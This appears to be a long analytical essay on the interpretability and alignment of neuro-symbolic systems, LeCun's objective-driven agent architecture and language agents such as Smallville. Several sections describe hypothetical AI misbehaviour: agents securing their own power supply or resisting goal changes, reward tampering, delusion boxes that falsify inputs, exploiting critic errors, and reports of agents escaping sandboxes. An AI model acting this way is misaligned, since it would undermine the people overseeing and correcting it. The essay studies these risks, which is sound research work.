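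Separate processing was not enough when the training data left out most combinations. In the next experiment, the systems saw only 16 of the 100 possible pairs. The even pairs combined 0 with 6, 2 with 8, 4 with 6 and 4 with 8, and the odd pairs combined 1 with 5, 3 with 7, 1 with 9 and 3 with 9, in either order. A network can get all of these sums right while misreading every digit if it reads 0, 1, 5 and 6 as 3, reads 2, 3, 7 and 8 as 5, and reads 4 and 9 as 7. DeepProbLog and Logic Tensor Networks both learned shortcuts that used only three digit symbols.

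The researchers tried three remedies. Reconstruction makes the system redraw the image from its symbols, which is hard if it has read two different digits as the same one. An entropy penalty encourages the network to use all ten symbols equally often. The third is to label the 4s and 9s. In theory those labels are sufficient, because once the network reads 4 correctly, 4 + 6 = 10 determines the 6, and the other sums determine the remaining even digits. Labelling the 9s does the same for the odd digits.

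The table gives F1 scores from 0 to 100, first for answers and then for digits. An F1 score falls when a system misses something or reports something that isn't there.

| Remedy | DeepProbLog | Semantic Loss | Logic Tensor Networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 85.1 / 0.1 | 99.3 / 0.2 | 98.1 / 0.3 |
| Reconstruction | 79.8 / 0.1 | 99.5 / 0.1 | 76.3 / 0.0 |
| Entropy | 98.1 / 0.1 | 99.4 / 0.1 | 81.9 / 53.9 |
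| Labels for 4 and 9 | 84.9 / 0.1 | 99.3 / 21.5 | 98.1 / 0.2 |
| Entropy and labels | 91.9 / 88.0 | 99.4 / 41.5 | 98.2 / 98.6 |
| All three | 95.4 / 96.2 | 99.5 / 47.2 | 98.1 / 98.5 |

Random guessing would score about 10 on the digits, so a score near zero means the network misread them consistently. No remedy worked by itself, and the labels that should have been sufficient barely helped until the researchers added the entropy penalty. Semantic Loss never learned good concepts even with the penalty, probably because its extra layer could turn wrong symbols into correct answers.

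Training on a second task as well worked much better. In another experiment, the systems saw only the pairs 0 and 1, 0 and 2, and 1 and 3. When they learned addition alone, they scored zero on recognizing the digits. Reading 0 as 1, 1 as 0, 2 as 1 and 3 as 4 still gives all three sums correctly. The systems scored between 38 and 78 on the digits when they learned multiplication alone, and at least 98 when they learned both tasks together.

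The second task has to be well chosen, however. In their survey, Marconato and colleagues describe a hypothetical system that trains on only 4 + 5 = 9 and 3 + 2 = 5 and must also predict whether the first digit is larger. A network that reads 2 as 1, 3 as 4, 4 as 3 and 5 as 6 still gets both sums and both comparisons right.

### Pedestrians and red lights

The driving task uses BDD-OIA, a set of dashcam frames labeled with 21 concepts, such as a red light or a person in the road, and four actions. The rules require the car to stop if it sees a red light or a pedestrian, so a network that misclassifies pedestrians as red lights still makes the car stop at the right times. But if engineers reuse the network in an ambulance that is allowed to cross red lights in an emergency, the ambulance could drive at a pedestrian.

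Marconato and colleagues trained DeepProbLog on about 16,000 frames, with these results:

| Training signal | Actions | Concepts |
|---|---|---|
| Correct actions only | 71.4 | 39.4 |
| With entropy penalty | 72.1 | 48.1 |
| With concept labels | 68.2 | 60.5 |
| With both | 68.3 | 61.7 |

Shortcuts explain only part of the low concept score in the first row. Even a network trained on concept labels alone scored only 60.3, and some of the labels were poor, especially those for left turns. The gap of about 21 points between the first row and the third is a better estimate of how much training on actions alone lowered the concept score.

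The survey acknowledges that it is hard to tell how common shortcuts are outside benchmarks. Shortcuts do no harm if people want only the answers and never reuse the concepts or rely on the explanations.

### Concepts that carry more than their names

Labelling every concept seems the obvious fix, and *concept bottleneck models* are usually trained that way. *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models* (2025) describes their two parts, a network that predicts concepts and a classifier that predicts the answer from those concepts. A model that identifies birds might first predict wing colour and beak shape, then use these to name the species. The classifier learns how to use the concepts, whereas the rules in a digit reader are fixed.

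The predicted concepts can still carry information that their names do not suggest, which researchers call leakage. Suppose the network gives "black wings" a probability of 0.91 for crows and 0.97 for ravens. Both predictions are correct, but the classifier can use the small difference to tell the species apart. A person reading the explanation would think the classifier had relied on wing colour. *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) adds that leakage also makes correcting a concept less useful as an intervention.

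*In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (2026) defines one form of leakage precisely. It occurs when

I(Ĉ; Y) > I(C; Y)

where C is the true value of a concept, Ĉ is the network's prediction, Y is the answer, and I measures how much knowing one quantity reveals about another. Forcing each concept to be simply 0 or 1 weakens leakage but does not end it, according to *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods* (2025). Nor does it help to finish training the concept network before training the classifier. *Towards learning to explain with concept bottleneck models* (2022) notes that researchers have found leakage in that arrangement too.

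A low leakage score can also mislead. *Measuring What Matters* (2026) measured leakage as how much more a design's predicted concepts revealed about the answer than the true concepts did. It compared four designs, with one training run each. The standard design scored 0.052, two variants scored 0.098 and 0.108, and a design called ECBM scored 0.002. But ECBM predicts the answer from the image rather than from its concepts, so its low score doesn't mean that its concepts explain the answer.

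*In Defense of Information Leakage* argues that leakage can be worth having. If designers leave out a concept that the task needs, a strict bottleneck can make the answers much less accurate. They then have to accept worse answers, find the missing concept, or let through information that is missing from the explanation.

### What wrong symbols mean for the three arguments

The opacity argument applies to these systems even though their rules are short, readable and, in most designs, actually used to compute the answer. The network that decides when "red light" applies is not readable. Inspecting the rules cannot reveal its mistakes, and the familiar label makes them easier to overlook. If the network mistakes a pedestrian for a red light, the car will stop and report a red light as the reason. A proof that the car always stops for pedestrians would cover only what the same network classifies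 as a pedestrian.

The mesa-optimization argument does not apply to a digit reader, because it only classifies images and has no inner search or objective of its own, even though training selects among many possible networks. Its failure is closer to goal misgeneralization, because it learned from correct answers and goes wrong only when the task changes.

The resemblance is even closer in agents that act. The survey describes an agent that must reach a pickaxe and a gem, in either order, before going to a door. Since the order doesn't matter, the agent may swap the two names and still do the task perfectly. If its next instruction mentioned only the gem, it could skilfully fetch the pickaxe, because it would be following a readable and correct instruction with the wrong meaning of "gem".

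Whether this is reward hacking depends on what the designers want. In the exclusive-or task, the evaluator gives the swapped network the same score as the correct one. Skalse and colleagues' definition requires the evaluator to rank a worse result above a better one, so a tie does not qualify. The driving results come closer. Adding concept labels improved the concepts by 21 points but lowered the action score by 3, so an evaluator that scored only actions would rank the network with worse concepts higher. If the designers need both good actions and good concepts, that evaluator is flawed, and ordinary training is a strong enough search to exploit it.

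### Counting shortcuts and removing them

Defenders of neuro-symbolic systems can reply that this form of opacity is unusually manageable. People know the rules, so they can work out which mistakes the rules would fail to catch, often before training anything. The countrss tool, part of the 2024 benchmark library rsbench, estimates how many shortcuts a task allows by turning the count into a logic problem. *Constraint-Based Analysis of Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Learning* (2026) traces shortcuts to symmetries in the rules, as when swapping 1 and 2 leaves every sum in a small puzzle correct. The survey also describes a 2026 procedure that checks whether any shortcut exists at all. A task can have shortcuts even when no two values can be swapped, so checking for swaps alone isn't enough.

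Once designers know where the ambiguity is, a few labels may remove it. One method gives the network a few labelled examples of each concept and makes it classify new images by their similarity to these examples. If images of the same concept form clear clusters, this provably reduces the number of shortcuts as much as labelling everything would.

Other methods identify which concepts need labels. One, *bears*, trains a small group of networks, usually 5 to 10, and encourages them to learn different shortcuts. The networks' predictions will match for green lights but differ for pedestrians and red lights, so people know which concepts to distrust and label first. A newer method, NeSyDM, does this with a single network and matches or beats *bears* at recognising concepts in unfamiliar conditions.

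Most designs cannot represent this kind of uncertainty because they estimate each concept separately. In the exclusive-or task, a network shown a 1 and a 0 should split its probability equally between "1 and 0" and "0 and 1". If it gives each digit a 50% chance of being a 1, it also assigns a 25% chance to "1 and 1", which leads to the wrong answer.

The reply is convincing for digits but much less so for driving. The survey's comparison of ten remedies lists labels and labelled examples as preventing all shortcuts in the arithmetic tasks and in two sets of visual puzzles. On the driving dataset BDD-OIA, researchers had tested only four of the ten, including those two, and none of the four prevented all shortcuts. In the worst case, designers would have to label every combination of concepts, which grows exponentially with the number of concepts. Large pretrained models could supply labels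 cheaply, but they sometimes misidentify even basic visual concepts.

Counting also becomes harder to use when a system learns its rules as well as its symbols. Such a system can combine wrong concepts with wrong rules and still answer correctly, so it can have far more possible shortcuts. Concept labels can make its concepts accurate without making its rules correct. The survey cites a related finding by Stein and colleagues (2025), who studied language models that had to produce both the symbols and a program to reason over them. The models invented symbols with little connection to the input but still answered with high accuracy.

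## LeCun's architecture: a fixed goal module and a learned critic

The digit readers learn their symbols but apply rules that people wrote. Yann LeCun, a Turing Award winner who was chief AI scientist at Meta in 2022, proposed an agent that learns nearly everything. *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence* (LeCun, 2022) describes a cognitive architecture in which a designer chooses and connects the modules, most of which are neural networks. The main exception is a module that holds the agent's basic goals. Designers write this module, and learning can't change it.

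Nobody could read this agent's memories or its picture of the world, because both are long lists of numbers. But people would know which part holds the goals and would have written that part themselves. LeCun thinks this makes such agents controllable. His critics mainly reply that a fixed goal module helps only if someone knows what to put in it.

### The modules and their costs

| Module | What it does | Where its behaviour comes from |
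|---|---|---|
| Perception | Estimates the current state of the world from sensor readings | Training |
| World model | Predicts the states that would follow from a series of actions | Training |
| Actor | Proposes actions and improves them | Search, plus trained networks for quick reactions |
| Short-term memory | Stores states and how costly they were | Records made as the agent runs |
| Configurator | Adjusts the other modules to suit the task | LeCun leaves open how it would learn to choose subgoals |
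| Intrinsic cost | Scores how bad a state is at that moment | Designers write it |
| Critic | Predicts later intrinsic cost | Training |

The intrinsic cost works like discomfort. LeCun suggests it could be high when a robot overheats or runs low on power, and low when the robot meets something new or sees that people nearby are happy. Meta AI's *Yann LeCun on a vision to make AI systems learn and reason* adds that breaking hard-coded rules of behaviour would also raise it. The agent tries to keep this cost low over the long run.

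The intrinsic cost only covers the present, so the agent also needs the critic to predict future cost. Suppose a robot stands near a stove, where its intrinsic cost is 0, and a minute later it has overheated and the cost is 8. The memory holds both records. If the critic predicted a cost of 2 from the earlier state, its squared error is 36, and training adjusts it to predict closer to 8 the next time the robot is near a stove.

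The total cost of a state s is the sum of the two parts, each of which can have several terms:

C(s) = IC(s) + TC(s)

IC(s) = u₁IC₁(s) + … + uₖICₖ(s)

TC(s) = v₁TC₁(s) + … + vₗTCₗ(s)

IC is the intrinsic cost and TC is the critic, or trainable cost. The configurator sets the weights u and v, so the agent can focus on different things at different times.

### One planning step

To plan, the agent goes through these steps:

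1. Perception estimates the current state.
2. The actor proposes a series of actions.
3. The world model predicts the states that would follow.
4. The cost module scores each predicted state and adds up the scores.
5. The actor changes the actions to lower the total, and repeats the prediction and scoring until it has found a cheap plan.
6. The agent carries out the first action, or the first few, and starts again from what it then perceives.

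Suppose a robot has to carry a cup across a room. To keep the arithmetic short, each plan below leads to a single predicted state, and all the weights are 1.

| Plan | Energy used (intrinsic) | Danger to people (intrinsic) | Later cost (critic) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Go straight, brushing past a child | 1 | 6 | 1 | 8 |
| Go round the table | 2 | 0 | 2 | 4 |
| Wait | 0 | 0 | 7 | 7 |

The robot goes round the table. Engineers have used this kind of planning, called model-predictive control, for decades. The main difference is that LeCun's agent learns its world model and part of its cost function.

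Two features of the 2022 design weaken the guarantee that a fixed cost module seems to offer. The first is the configurator. If it lowered the weight on danger from 1 to 0.25, the total cost of going straight would be 3.5 and the robot would brush past the child, even though nothing inside the intrinsic cost module had changed. LeCun warns that complicated adjustments to the intrinsic cost could make an agent's basic drives, including its safety guardrails, hard to control. Designers could address this by also fixing the weights on the guardrails.

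The second is that the agent does not always plan. Because planning is slow, LeCun has the agent train a faster network to copy the actions that planning would have chosen. This network picks an action directly from the perceived state, without using the world model or the cost module. It resembles a Soar chunk, which stores the result of earlier reasoning and can apply in the wrong situation if it omits a condition. If the robot practised its route in an empty room, the network might send it straight across when a child is there. This error would be harder to find than one in a Soar chunk, which people can read, because it would be somewhere in the network's weights.

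### "By design, not by fine-tuning"

LeCun expects objectives to be easier to write than behaviour. A programmer who scripts a robot's actions has to foresee every situation, but a robot with an objective can work out what to do when something unexpected happens. In *Objective-Driven AI*, the slides for a lecture at Harvard, LeCun (2024) promised systems that are controllable and safe "by design, not by fine-tuning". Fine-tuning is the extra training that developers use to make language models behave. In LeCun's design, unchangeable guardrail costs apply to every state in a plan and at every level of planning, from the choice of a route down to individual movements.

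In the same slides, LeCun argues that language models can't be made reliable. If each token (a word or part of a word) has a probability e of taking the answer off track, an answer of n tokens is correct with probability (1 − e)ⁿ. At an error rate of one in a thousand, a 1,000-token answer would have only a 37% chance of being correct. But this argument assumes that errors are independent and that the model never corrects one, and it has held up poorly. LeCun now says that AI can prove mathematical theorems, which requires long chains of correct steps.

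The argument about control doesn't depend on that calculation. LeCun's planner, unlike a language model, has a separate place where a designer can write a constraint that the planner must check before it acts.

LeCun left Meta in late 2025 to start AMI Labs, a company based in Paris (O'Brien, 2026, *All the world's a robot-staging ground for tech entrepreneurs building 'physical AI'*). Tech Times' *Yann LeCun World Models Bet* (2026) puts its funding at $1.03 billion. On its website, AMI Labs describes agents that predict the results of their actions and plan "subject to safety guardrails". LeCun's April 2026 lecture slides, *World Models*, present the full 2022 architecture as a long-term vision. The slides include robots that already plan with learned world models, but in the diagram of one such planner, the only term in the cost function is the distance between the predicted state and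 the target. These robots are evidence that the planning works, but they don't test the guardrails.

LeCun remains confident after a year in which AI agents broke out of their test environments. In *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*, Forlini (2026) quotes him blaming badly designed sandboxes, the enclosures meant to contain the agents, and saying the agents did exactly what people had asked. At a meeting in Seoul in October, LeCun said future objective-driven systems could check safety constraints before acting. He conceded that this would not be simple but called it a problem that engineering can solve, according to *图灵奖得主杨立昆* (2026), from the Chinese financial news site 金融界.

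### What to write in the fixed module

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who works on the motivations of brain-like AI, disagrees about how much engineering remains. In *LeCun's "A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence" has an unsolved technical alignment problem* (2023), he accepts much of the architecture and focuses on the intrinsic cost. LeCun's paper gives a few examples of what might go into it but no code, and Byrnes argues that following those examples would probably produce an agent that tries to escape human control.

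Some of the suggested drives favour this directly. If a robot dislikes having a low battery and can foresee that people might not recharge it, it has a reason to secure its own power supply. A curious robot has a reason to stop people from limiting what it can explore. Both examples apply Omohundro's argument about self-protection and resources to drives on LeCun's list. Byrnes thinks removing those drives would not help much, because an agent may need curiosity to learn at all, and even a useful goal such as designing a better solar cell gives it reasons to want resources and to avoid being switched off.

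Many people are excellent colleagues despite having selfish drives, but Byrnes replies that most people also care about others for their own sake, and that treating a sociopath kindly doesn't produce kindness in return. An agent would need a similar drive to care about others in its intrinsic cost, and nobody knows how to write one. Human brains show that such a drive is possible in principle, but they are uncertain evidence for AI because human kindness may depend on growing up with a human body among other people.

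LeCun's paper suggests making the agent feel good when it sees joy in people nearby or receives their praise. Byrnes guesses at how a programmer might do this:

1. Record video from the robot's cameras.
2. Pay people to score each frame from 1 to 10 on questions such as whether someone nearby is happy, in pain or praising the robot.
3. Train a network to predict a weighted average of those scores.
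4. Freeze the network and put it in the intrinsic cost module.

The frozen network would probably give a very high score to a room full of people whom the robot had strapped to beds and drugged until they thanked it. Byrnes sees no strong reason in the design to expect that the robot wouldn't do this, though he doesn't claim that it necessarily would. In a less gruesome version, the robot discovers that it enjoys films of happy people, starts making its own, and finds that certain odd visual textures raise the score far higher than any real person could.

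One commenter objected that the cost module would receive the agent's internal description of the world instead of raw video. This might make the texture trick harder, but it creates another problem because the agent's internal descriptions change as it learns, while the module that interprets them stays the same. Suppose a guardrail treats the third number in the description as the distance to the nearest person. If further training moves that information elsewhere, the guardrail will still run without errors, but it will measure something else. The digit readers had a similar problem, with correct rules applied to symbols that didn't mean what people thought.

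### Why search finds the critic's mistakes

Byrnes points out that the frozen score must be applied to scenes, and the critic to plans, that are unlike anything in the agent's training. Both will make mistakes, and planning makes those mistakes matter more because the agent picks whichever plan it rates best.

To estimate roughly how large this effect is, suppose every plan has the same true cost and the critic's errors follow a standard normal distribution, so that they average zero and about two-thirds of them are smaller than 1 in magnitude. The critic is then right on average across all plans, but on average it underestimates the cost of the plan the agent chooses, because the agent chooses the plan with the lowest estimated cost.

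| Plans compared | Average amount by which the critic underestimates the chosen plan's cost |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0 |
| 10 | 1.5 |
| 100 | 2.5 |
| 10,000 | 3.9 |
| 1,000,000 | 4.9 |

A better planner is therefore more mistaken about its own choice, even with the same critic.

This doesn't by itself show that planning does harm, because real plans also differ in true cost. If those costs vary as much as the errors do, the best-looking of 10,000 plans will appear 5.4 units better than average and actually be 2.7 units better, so the agent still gains from searching, though less than it predicted.

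A critic that is usually accurate but occasionally very wrong is dangerous. Suppose it underestimates the cost of one plan in a thousand by 20 units. An agent that considers 100 plans has about a 10% chance of encountering such a plan. One that considers 10,000 will almost certainly encounter one and choose it. LeCun's agent may need fewer attempts, because it can calculate which small change to a plan would lower the predicted cost most, make that change, and repeat. Researchers use much the same method to construct adversarial examples, inputs with small changes that make a network give a badly wrong answer. Byrnes notes that nobody has found a reliable defence against them.

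LeCun's agent can learn from such mistakes. It carries out only the first part of a plan before planning again, and if the result differs from the prediction, it can retrain the critic or the world model. This should work well for a robot that keeps dropping cups. It works less well when a mistake can't be undone, and it doesn't correct flaws in the intrinsic cost itself. The robot with the strange films would have no prediction error to learn from, because its cost would be just as low as the critic had predicted.

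Byrnes also considers penalising plans that are unlike anything the agent has seen. Some version of this may work, but the obvious ones would stop the agent from having new ideas, which is much of the reason for building it.

### Leventov's reply

Roman Leventov, who had commented on a draft of Byrnes's post, argued that changes might make the architecture safe. Leventov was less troubled than Byrnes by an agent with mixed motives, because people have them too and a completely obedient robot could be dangerous in the wrong hands.

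Leventov's main suggestion is an extra module called an Altruism Controller. It would learn how much the altruistic and self-interested parts of the cost usually contribute to the agent's plans in each type of situation. For example, saving energy would normally determine how the robot moves its arm, while people's happiness would determine how it spends the day. If self-interest played an unusually large part in a plan for the day, or if the situation was completely new, the module would make the agent reconsider at a higher level.

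This could catch some bad plans, such as a robot seizing a power supply. It would be less useful against the plan to drug patients, which scores very well on the parts of the cost that reward kindness, though the module might still react to how unfamiliar the situation was. Leventov admits that the module could fail, and that a robot able to tamper with its own parts could disable it along with the supposedly unchangeable cost module.

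Leventov also proposed that the critic include components trained to judge whether a plan meets human standards in ethics, science and other disciplines. Byrnes replied that even if only one person's standards mattered, he would have no idea what code to write. This repeats the original objection, which Leventov's proposal does not answer. In the comments on Byrnes's post, Leventov suggested a more practical way to handle the problem of shifting descriptions, which was to make the world model learn slowly enough for its human and machine interpreters to keep up. The drawback would be considerable, since Leventov thought the highest levels might have to stay nearly unchanged for five years at a time.

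### Fooling the evaluator or rewriting it

Making the cost module unchangeable protects its code, much as EURISKO's protected layer did. It doesn't protect what goes into it.

Mark Ring and Laurent Orseau examined this in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (2011). They imagined ideal agents with unlimited computing power and gave each a "delusion box", a device between the world and the agent's senses that the agent could program to show it anything. An agent that wanted reward would program the box to show the highest possible reward. One that wanted to reach a goal would program it to show the goal as reached, and one that wanted to predict its observations would make them trivially predictable. Only an agent that wanted knowledge had no lasting use for the box, because it could learn nothing about the world from it.

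In LeCun's architecture, the intrinsic cost scores a state produced by perception or the world model. If the cost is lower when people are happy, a robot could reduce it by filling its camera's view with smiling faces on a screen, without altering the cost module. A well-written cost can penalize this plan only if the world model's predicted state distinguishes "I am looking at a screen" from "people are happy". Otherwise, the robot has no reason to prefer real people.

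An agent might instead rewrite its reward function, the code that scores outcomes. Tom Everitt, Marcus Hutter and colleagues showed in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (2019) that a simple change in planning removes one incentive to do this. The agent scores predicted outcomes with its current reward function, even if the function would be different by the time they occur.

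| Plan | Score by the function it would have afterwards | Score by its present function |
|---|---|---|
| Make ten coffees | 10 | 10 |
| Rewrite the function to give 1,000 points and make nothing | 1,000 | 0 |
| Let its owner change the goal to tea, then make ten teas | 10 | 0 |

An agent that uses the middle column rewrites its reward function, while one that uses the last column makes coffee. But the coffee-making robot has a reason to stop its owner from changing its goal, and people would want to be able to change it. Everitt and colleagues describe another variant that plans as if its current reward function will always guide its actions. This robot expects to keep making coffee whatever its owner does, so it has no reason to resist. None of these designs prevents the delusion box, in which the agent leaves its reward function alone and falsifies the function's input.

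LeCun's planner already has the first of these protections, because it uses its current intrinsic cost module to evaluate the states it predicts. The critic may weaken this protection, because it learns to predict the costs the module recorded, whatever caused them. If the recorded cost once happened to fall when a poster covered the robot's camera, the critic could learn to favour plans that lead to a covered camera.

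### Removing illegal actions before scoring

When a guardrail is one cost among several, the others can outweigh it. In the cup example, suppose something blocks the way round the table and the delivery becomes more urgent, which raises the cost of waiting from 7 to 9. Going straight has a cost of 8, so the robot now brushes past the child.

Holtman (2021), in *Demanding and Designing Aligned Cognitive Architectures*, takes the constraint out of the sum. The design is based on a company whose legal compliance officers block illegal proposals, however profitable. In Holtman's law-abiding reward maximizer, one module lists the possible actions, and an expert system removes the illegal ones using rules that programmers have translated from the law. Another module then estimates how profitable the remaining actions would be, and the agent picks the best. Holtman says that companies routinely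 use designs like this, and that people can audit the rules, as they could with MYCIN. The technique gets little attention because it's old and involves no learning.

The filter guarantees that the agent never takes an action the rules classify as illegal. The objection is that the agent still searches for profit among the remaining actions, so it will tend to find the most profitable harm that the rules allow. Suppose the agent is choosing an advert for a 15-year-old, and the law bans gambling adverts for minors but doesn't count games that sell random prizes as gambling. A casino advert would earn 9 cents, an advert for one of these games 7 cents, and an advert for football boots 3 cents. The filter removes the casino advert, so the agent chooses the game. If a neural network supplies the user's age and gets it wrong, the filter may allow the casino advert too.

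Holtman discusses a case in which a company's AI treats regulatory fines as a price. The AI learns which customers are likely to complain to a regulator and withholds expensive services from the rest. If mistreating a customer saves $10 and a complaint leads to a $100 fine, mistreatment saves money on average when the chance of a complaint is below 10%.

| Chance that the customer complains | Expected fine | Expected fine if the AI counts it 100 times over |
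|---|---|---|
| 50% | $50, so the AI treats the customer properly | $5,000, so properly |
| 1% | $1, so badly | $100, so properly |
| 0.05% | $0.05, so badly | $5, so badly |

One of Holtman's suggestions is to count the fine 100 times over, which protects the customer in the middle row. But the agent still gains by mistreating the customer least likely to complain, so Holtman prefers a penalty that measures bad treatment directly, where designers can write one.

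A more unusual suggestion is to give the AI a world model that is wrong in a chosen way. If the model leaves out the regulator, the AI can't work out who is likely to complain. Holtman compares this to a shopkeeper who knows that one group of customers is more profitable but ignores this when deciding how to treat people. In the example above, though, leaving out the regulator would also remove the only reason to treat anyone properly, and the AI would mistreat all three customers equally, so the method also needs a direct penalty. It is easier to apply to a model that people have built by hand, since nobody can reliably edit one chosen fact out of a large neural network. Holtman avoids this problem by leaving the network unchanged and wrapping it in a readable diagram of causes and effects, which produces the intended wrong predictions.

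### Labelled modules with unreadable contents

LeCun's architecture is close to one of Hubinger and colleagues' mixed designs, with a planner that people build and an objective that is partly learned, so training is less likely to produce a hidden search. Byrnes thinks the world model is unlikely to secretly contain its own planner, and that designers could guard against this. But the planner also minimises the predictions of the critic, which is learned rather than written by people. The agent can therefore pursue something its designers never intended without any hidden search, so the mesa-optimization argument is less important here than it first appears.

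People disagree about how much the labels on the modules help. Byrnes wrote in the comments that even if each module is a trillion unreadable numbers, it helps to know where each module is stored, what it does and how training updates it. Another commenter found the labels confusing and suggested ignoring them, since the actor and the critic might each develop a rough world model of their own, and the module that is supposed to hold only facts might come to hold values too. Byrnes answered that the algorithm would work the same way, and be just as dangerous, under any labels. Researchers would know to look for the goals of LeCun's agent in the critic, whereas in an ordinary language model they first have to find where anything resembling a goal is. Byrnes suggests that if they learned to read the critic well enough, they could compare the agent's goals with what its designers intended, without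 needing a perfect intrinsic cost.

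## Smallville's generative agents and the claim that language agents are easier to align

The fixed goal module in LeCun's architecture has to be written in code, and nobody knows how to write code that specifies kindness. A language agent seems to avoid this problem because its designer can state a goal in ordinary language and rely on the language model to interpret it. In 2023, two philosophers argued that this makes language agents much easier to align than other advanced AI, and that widespread use of language agents should cut the risk of catastrophe roughly tenfold. Their main example was a simulated village called Smallville.

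### How a resident of Smallville decides what to do

*Generative Agents* (Park, Morris and colleagues, 2023) describes Smallville, the setting of a computer game that resembles The Sims. GPT-3.5, the language model behind ChatGPT at the time, runs all 25 characters. Each character begins as a paragraph of description. John Lin, for example, runs a pharmacy, loves to help people, and lives with his wife and son. The program splits the paragraph into phrases and stores each one as a memory in a list called the memory stream. It then adds everything the character sees, does and hears to the same list.

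The list soon becomes too long for the model to read at every step, so the program chooses which memories to show it. It scores each memory on three measures:

- Recency falls by 0.5% for every hour of game time since the program last retrieved the memory.
- Importance is a rating from 1 to 10 that the language model assigns when the memory is new. Cleaning a room gets a 2, and asking someone on a date gets an 8.
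- Relevance is how close the memory is in meaning to the present situation.

The program rescales each measure so that the lowest memory gets 0 and the highest gets 1, then adds the three together. Suppose someone asks Isabella, who works at the café, about a Valentine's Day party. She has only three memories, which the program last retrieved 1, 10 and 20 hours ago. With made-up ratings for importance and relevance, the scores might be:

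| Memory | Recency | Importance | Relevance | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Setting out the pastries | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.14 | 1.14 |
| The refrigerator is empty | 0.51 | 0.25 | 0.00 | 0.76 |
| Talking to Maria about planning the party | 0.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 2.00 |

The conversation with Maria comes first, even though it is the oldest memory.

The character reflects two or three times a day, when enough important things have happened. The model reads the 100 latest memories and proposes three questions about them, such as what a student named Klaus is passionate about. The program retrieves memories relevant to each question, and the model draws conclusions from them, citing the memories it used. One conclusion was that Klaus is dedicated to his research on gentrification. The program adds the conclusions to the memory stream too, so later reflections can build on them.

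The model also plans each character's day. It writes an outline in five to eight parts, divides it into hours, then divides those into steps of 5 to 15 minutes. When Park and colleagues left out the planning and only prompted the model for what Klaus should do next, he ate lunch at noon, 12:30 and 1. At each step of the game, the model decides whether the character should continue with the plan or react to something new.

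### What the written goals did and did not control

A single line in Isabella's memory about wanting to hold a party was enough to make her organise one. She invited guests and decorated the café, and 12 other characters had heard about the party by the end of two game days. Five of them came. Park and colleagues interviewed the seven who stayed away. Three had other commitments. The other four said they were interested but made no plan to go, so anyone relying on their stated wishes would have wrongly predicted that they would attend.

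Storing a belief also didn't guarantee that a character would use it. Tom remembered that he meant to discuss the local election with Isabella at the party, but was unsure whether there was a party, because the program had retrieved one memory and missed the other. A safety rule could fail in the same way if, for example, an agent's memory contains "never share customers' addresses" but the program doesn't retrieve that line when a courier asks for an address. Developers can log every prompt to see which memories the model received, but they can't do the same for a neural network's own knowledge.

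Isabella's interests also drifted. Other characters suggested turning her party into a Shakespeare reading or a networking event. These ideas didn't fit her description, but she rarely refused, and she later told an interviewer that she was very interested in literature. Park and colleagues suspect instruction tuning, the training that makes a language model follow requests politely, caused this. If so, a disposition from the model's training overrode the character her designers had written.

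These observations come from one simulation. The formal experiment instead measured believability, by having one hundred people rank the characters' interview answers. They ranked the full design above versions without reflection or planning and above human workers playing the same characters, but a character can be believable without being obedient. Park and colleagues expect agents like these to inherit any flaws in the language model, and think the fundamental remedy is to align the model.

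### Why sentences might be safer than rewards

Simon Goldstein and Cameron Domenico Kirk-Giannini drew a more hopeful conclusion from Smallville in *Language Agents Reduce the Risk of Existential Catastrophe* (2023). They argue that language agents reduce or remove three problems: reward misspecification (their name for the problem behind reward hacking), goal misgeneralization and uninterpretability.

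Their example of misspecification is a robot trained to stack a red Lego brick on a blue one. Its designers rewarded it for the height of the red brick's underside, so it learned to flip the brick over instead. A language agent would receive the instruction "Put the red Legos on top of the blue Legos." Its model distinguishes stacking a brick from flipping it over, so designers don't need a formula for stacking.

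They treat misgeneralization in the same way. In one experiment, an agent trained to open chests with keys also learned to collect keys for their own sake, and kept doing so when there were far more keys than chests. A language agent that knows what keys are for would stop when it had enough. Another agent, trained to find a yellow diagonal line, tended to choose a yellow gem over a red line, because its training had not settled whether colour or shape mattered. A designer can tell a language agent whether colour or shape matters.

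Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini compare the interpretability of language agents to that of people. Nobody can read a person's neurons, but we can usually explain what someone does by what they want and believe. A language agent stores its wants, beliefs and plans as sentences, and the scaffold makes the model use them. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini accept that the model's own workings remain unreadable, but they think people can work around this by reading the agent's plans, and perhaps by having a weaker AI check them automatically.

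### From 10% to 0.05%

To quantify this, they start from the philosopher Joe Carlsmith's 2021 estimates. The probability in each row below is conditional on the rows above it, and all four assume that someone builds artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI with broadly human-level abilities. Multiplying the four probabilities gives the risk of catastrophe from AI that escapes human control.

| Claim | Carlsmith | Large reductions | Milder reductions |
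|---|---|---|---|
| Making AGI that won't seek power is much harder than making equally able AGI that might | 40% | 4% | 20% |
| Some AGI meets situations in which it does seek power | 65% | 32.5% | 49% |
| People lose control of the future for good | 40% | 4% | 20% |
| That loss counts as an existential catastrophe | 95% | 95% | 95% |
| Result | about 10% | about 0.05% | about 1.9% |

Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini get the two revised columns by translating words into numbers in two ways. They believe that language agents reduce the probability of the claims about difficulty and loss of control "very substantially" and that of the claim about power-seeking moderately. If "very substantially" means dividing by ten and "moderately" means halving, the risk falls by a factor of 200. If they mean cuts of 50% and 25%, it falls by a factor of about five. They offer both as illustrations, and their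 own summary is between the two, at a drop of about one order of magnitude.

Most of the drop comes from the two divisions by ten. Putting Carlsmith's figures back into the second column shows how much each one matters:

| Figure restored to Carlsmith's value | Risk |
|---|---|
| None | 0.05% |
| Power-seeking (65%) | 0.1% |
| Difficulty (40%) | 0.5% |
| Loss of control (40%) | 0.5% |
| Difficulty and loss of control | 4.9% |

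Halving the power-seeking claim therefore hardly matters. The result depends on whether stating goals in words makes alignment easy and whether reading an agent's plans lets people stop it in time.

These two reductions aren't independent. The figure for loss of control applies only to worlds in which alignment is hard even though language agents exist. One likely reason it would be hard is that written goals and plans are a poor guide to what agents do. If so, reading the plans would also be a poor way to catch dangerous agents, so the second reduction should be less than the tenfold reduction applied first.

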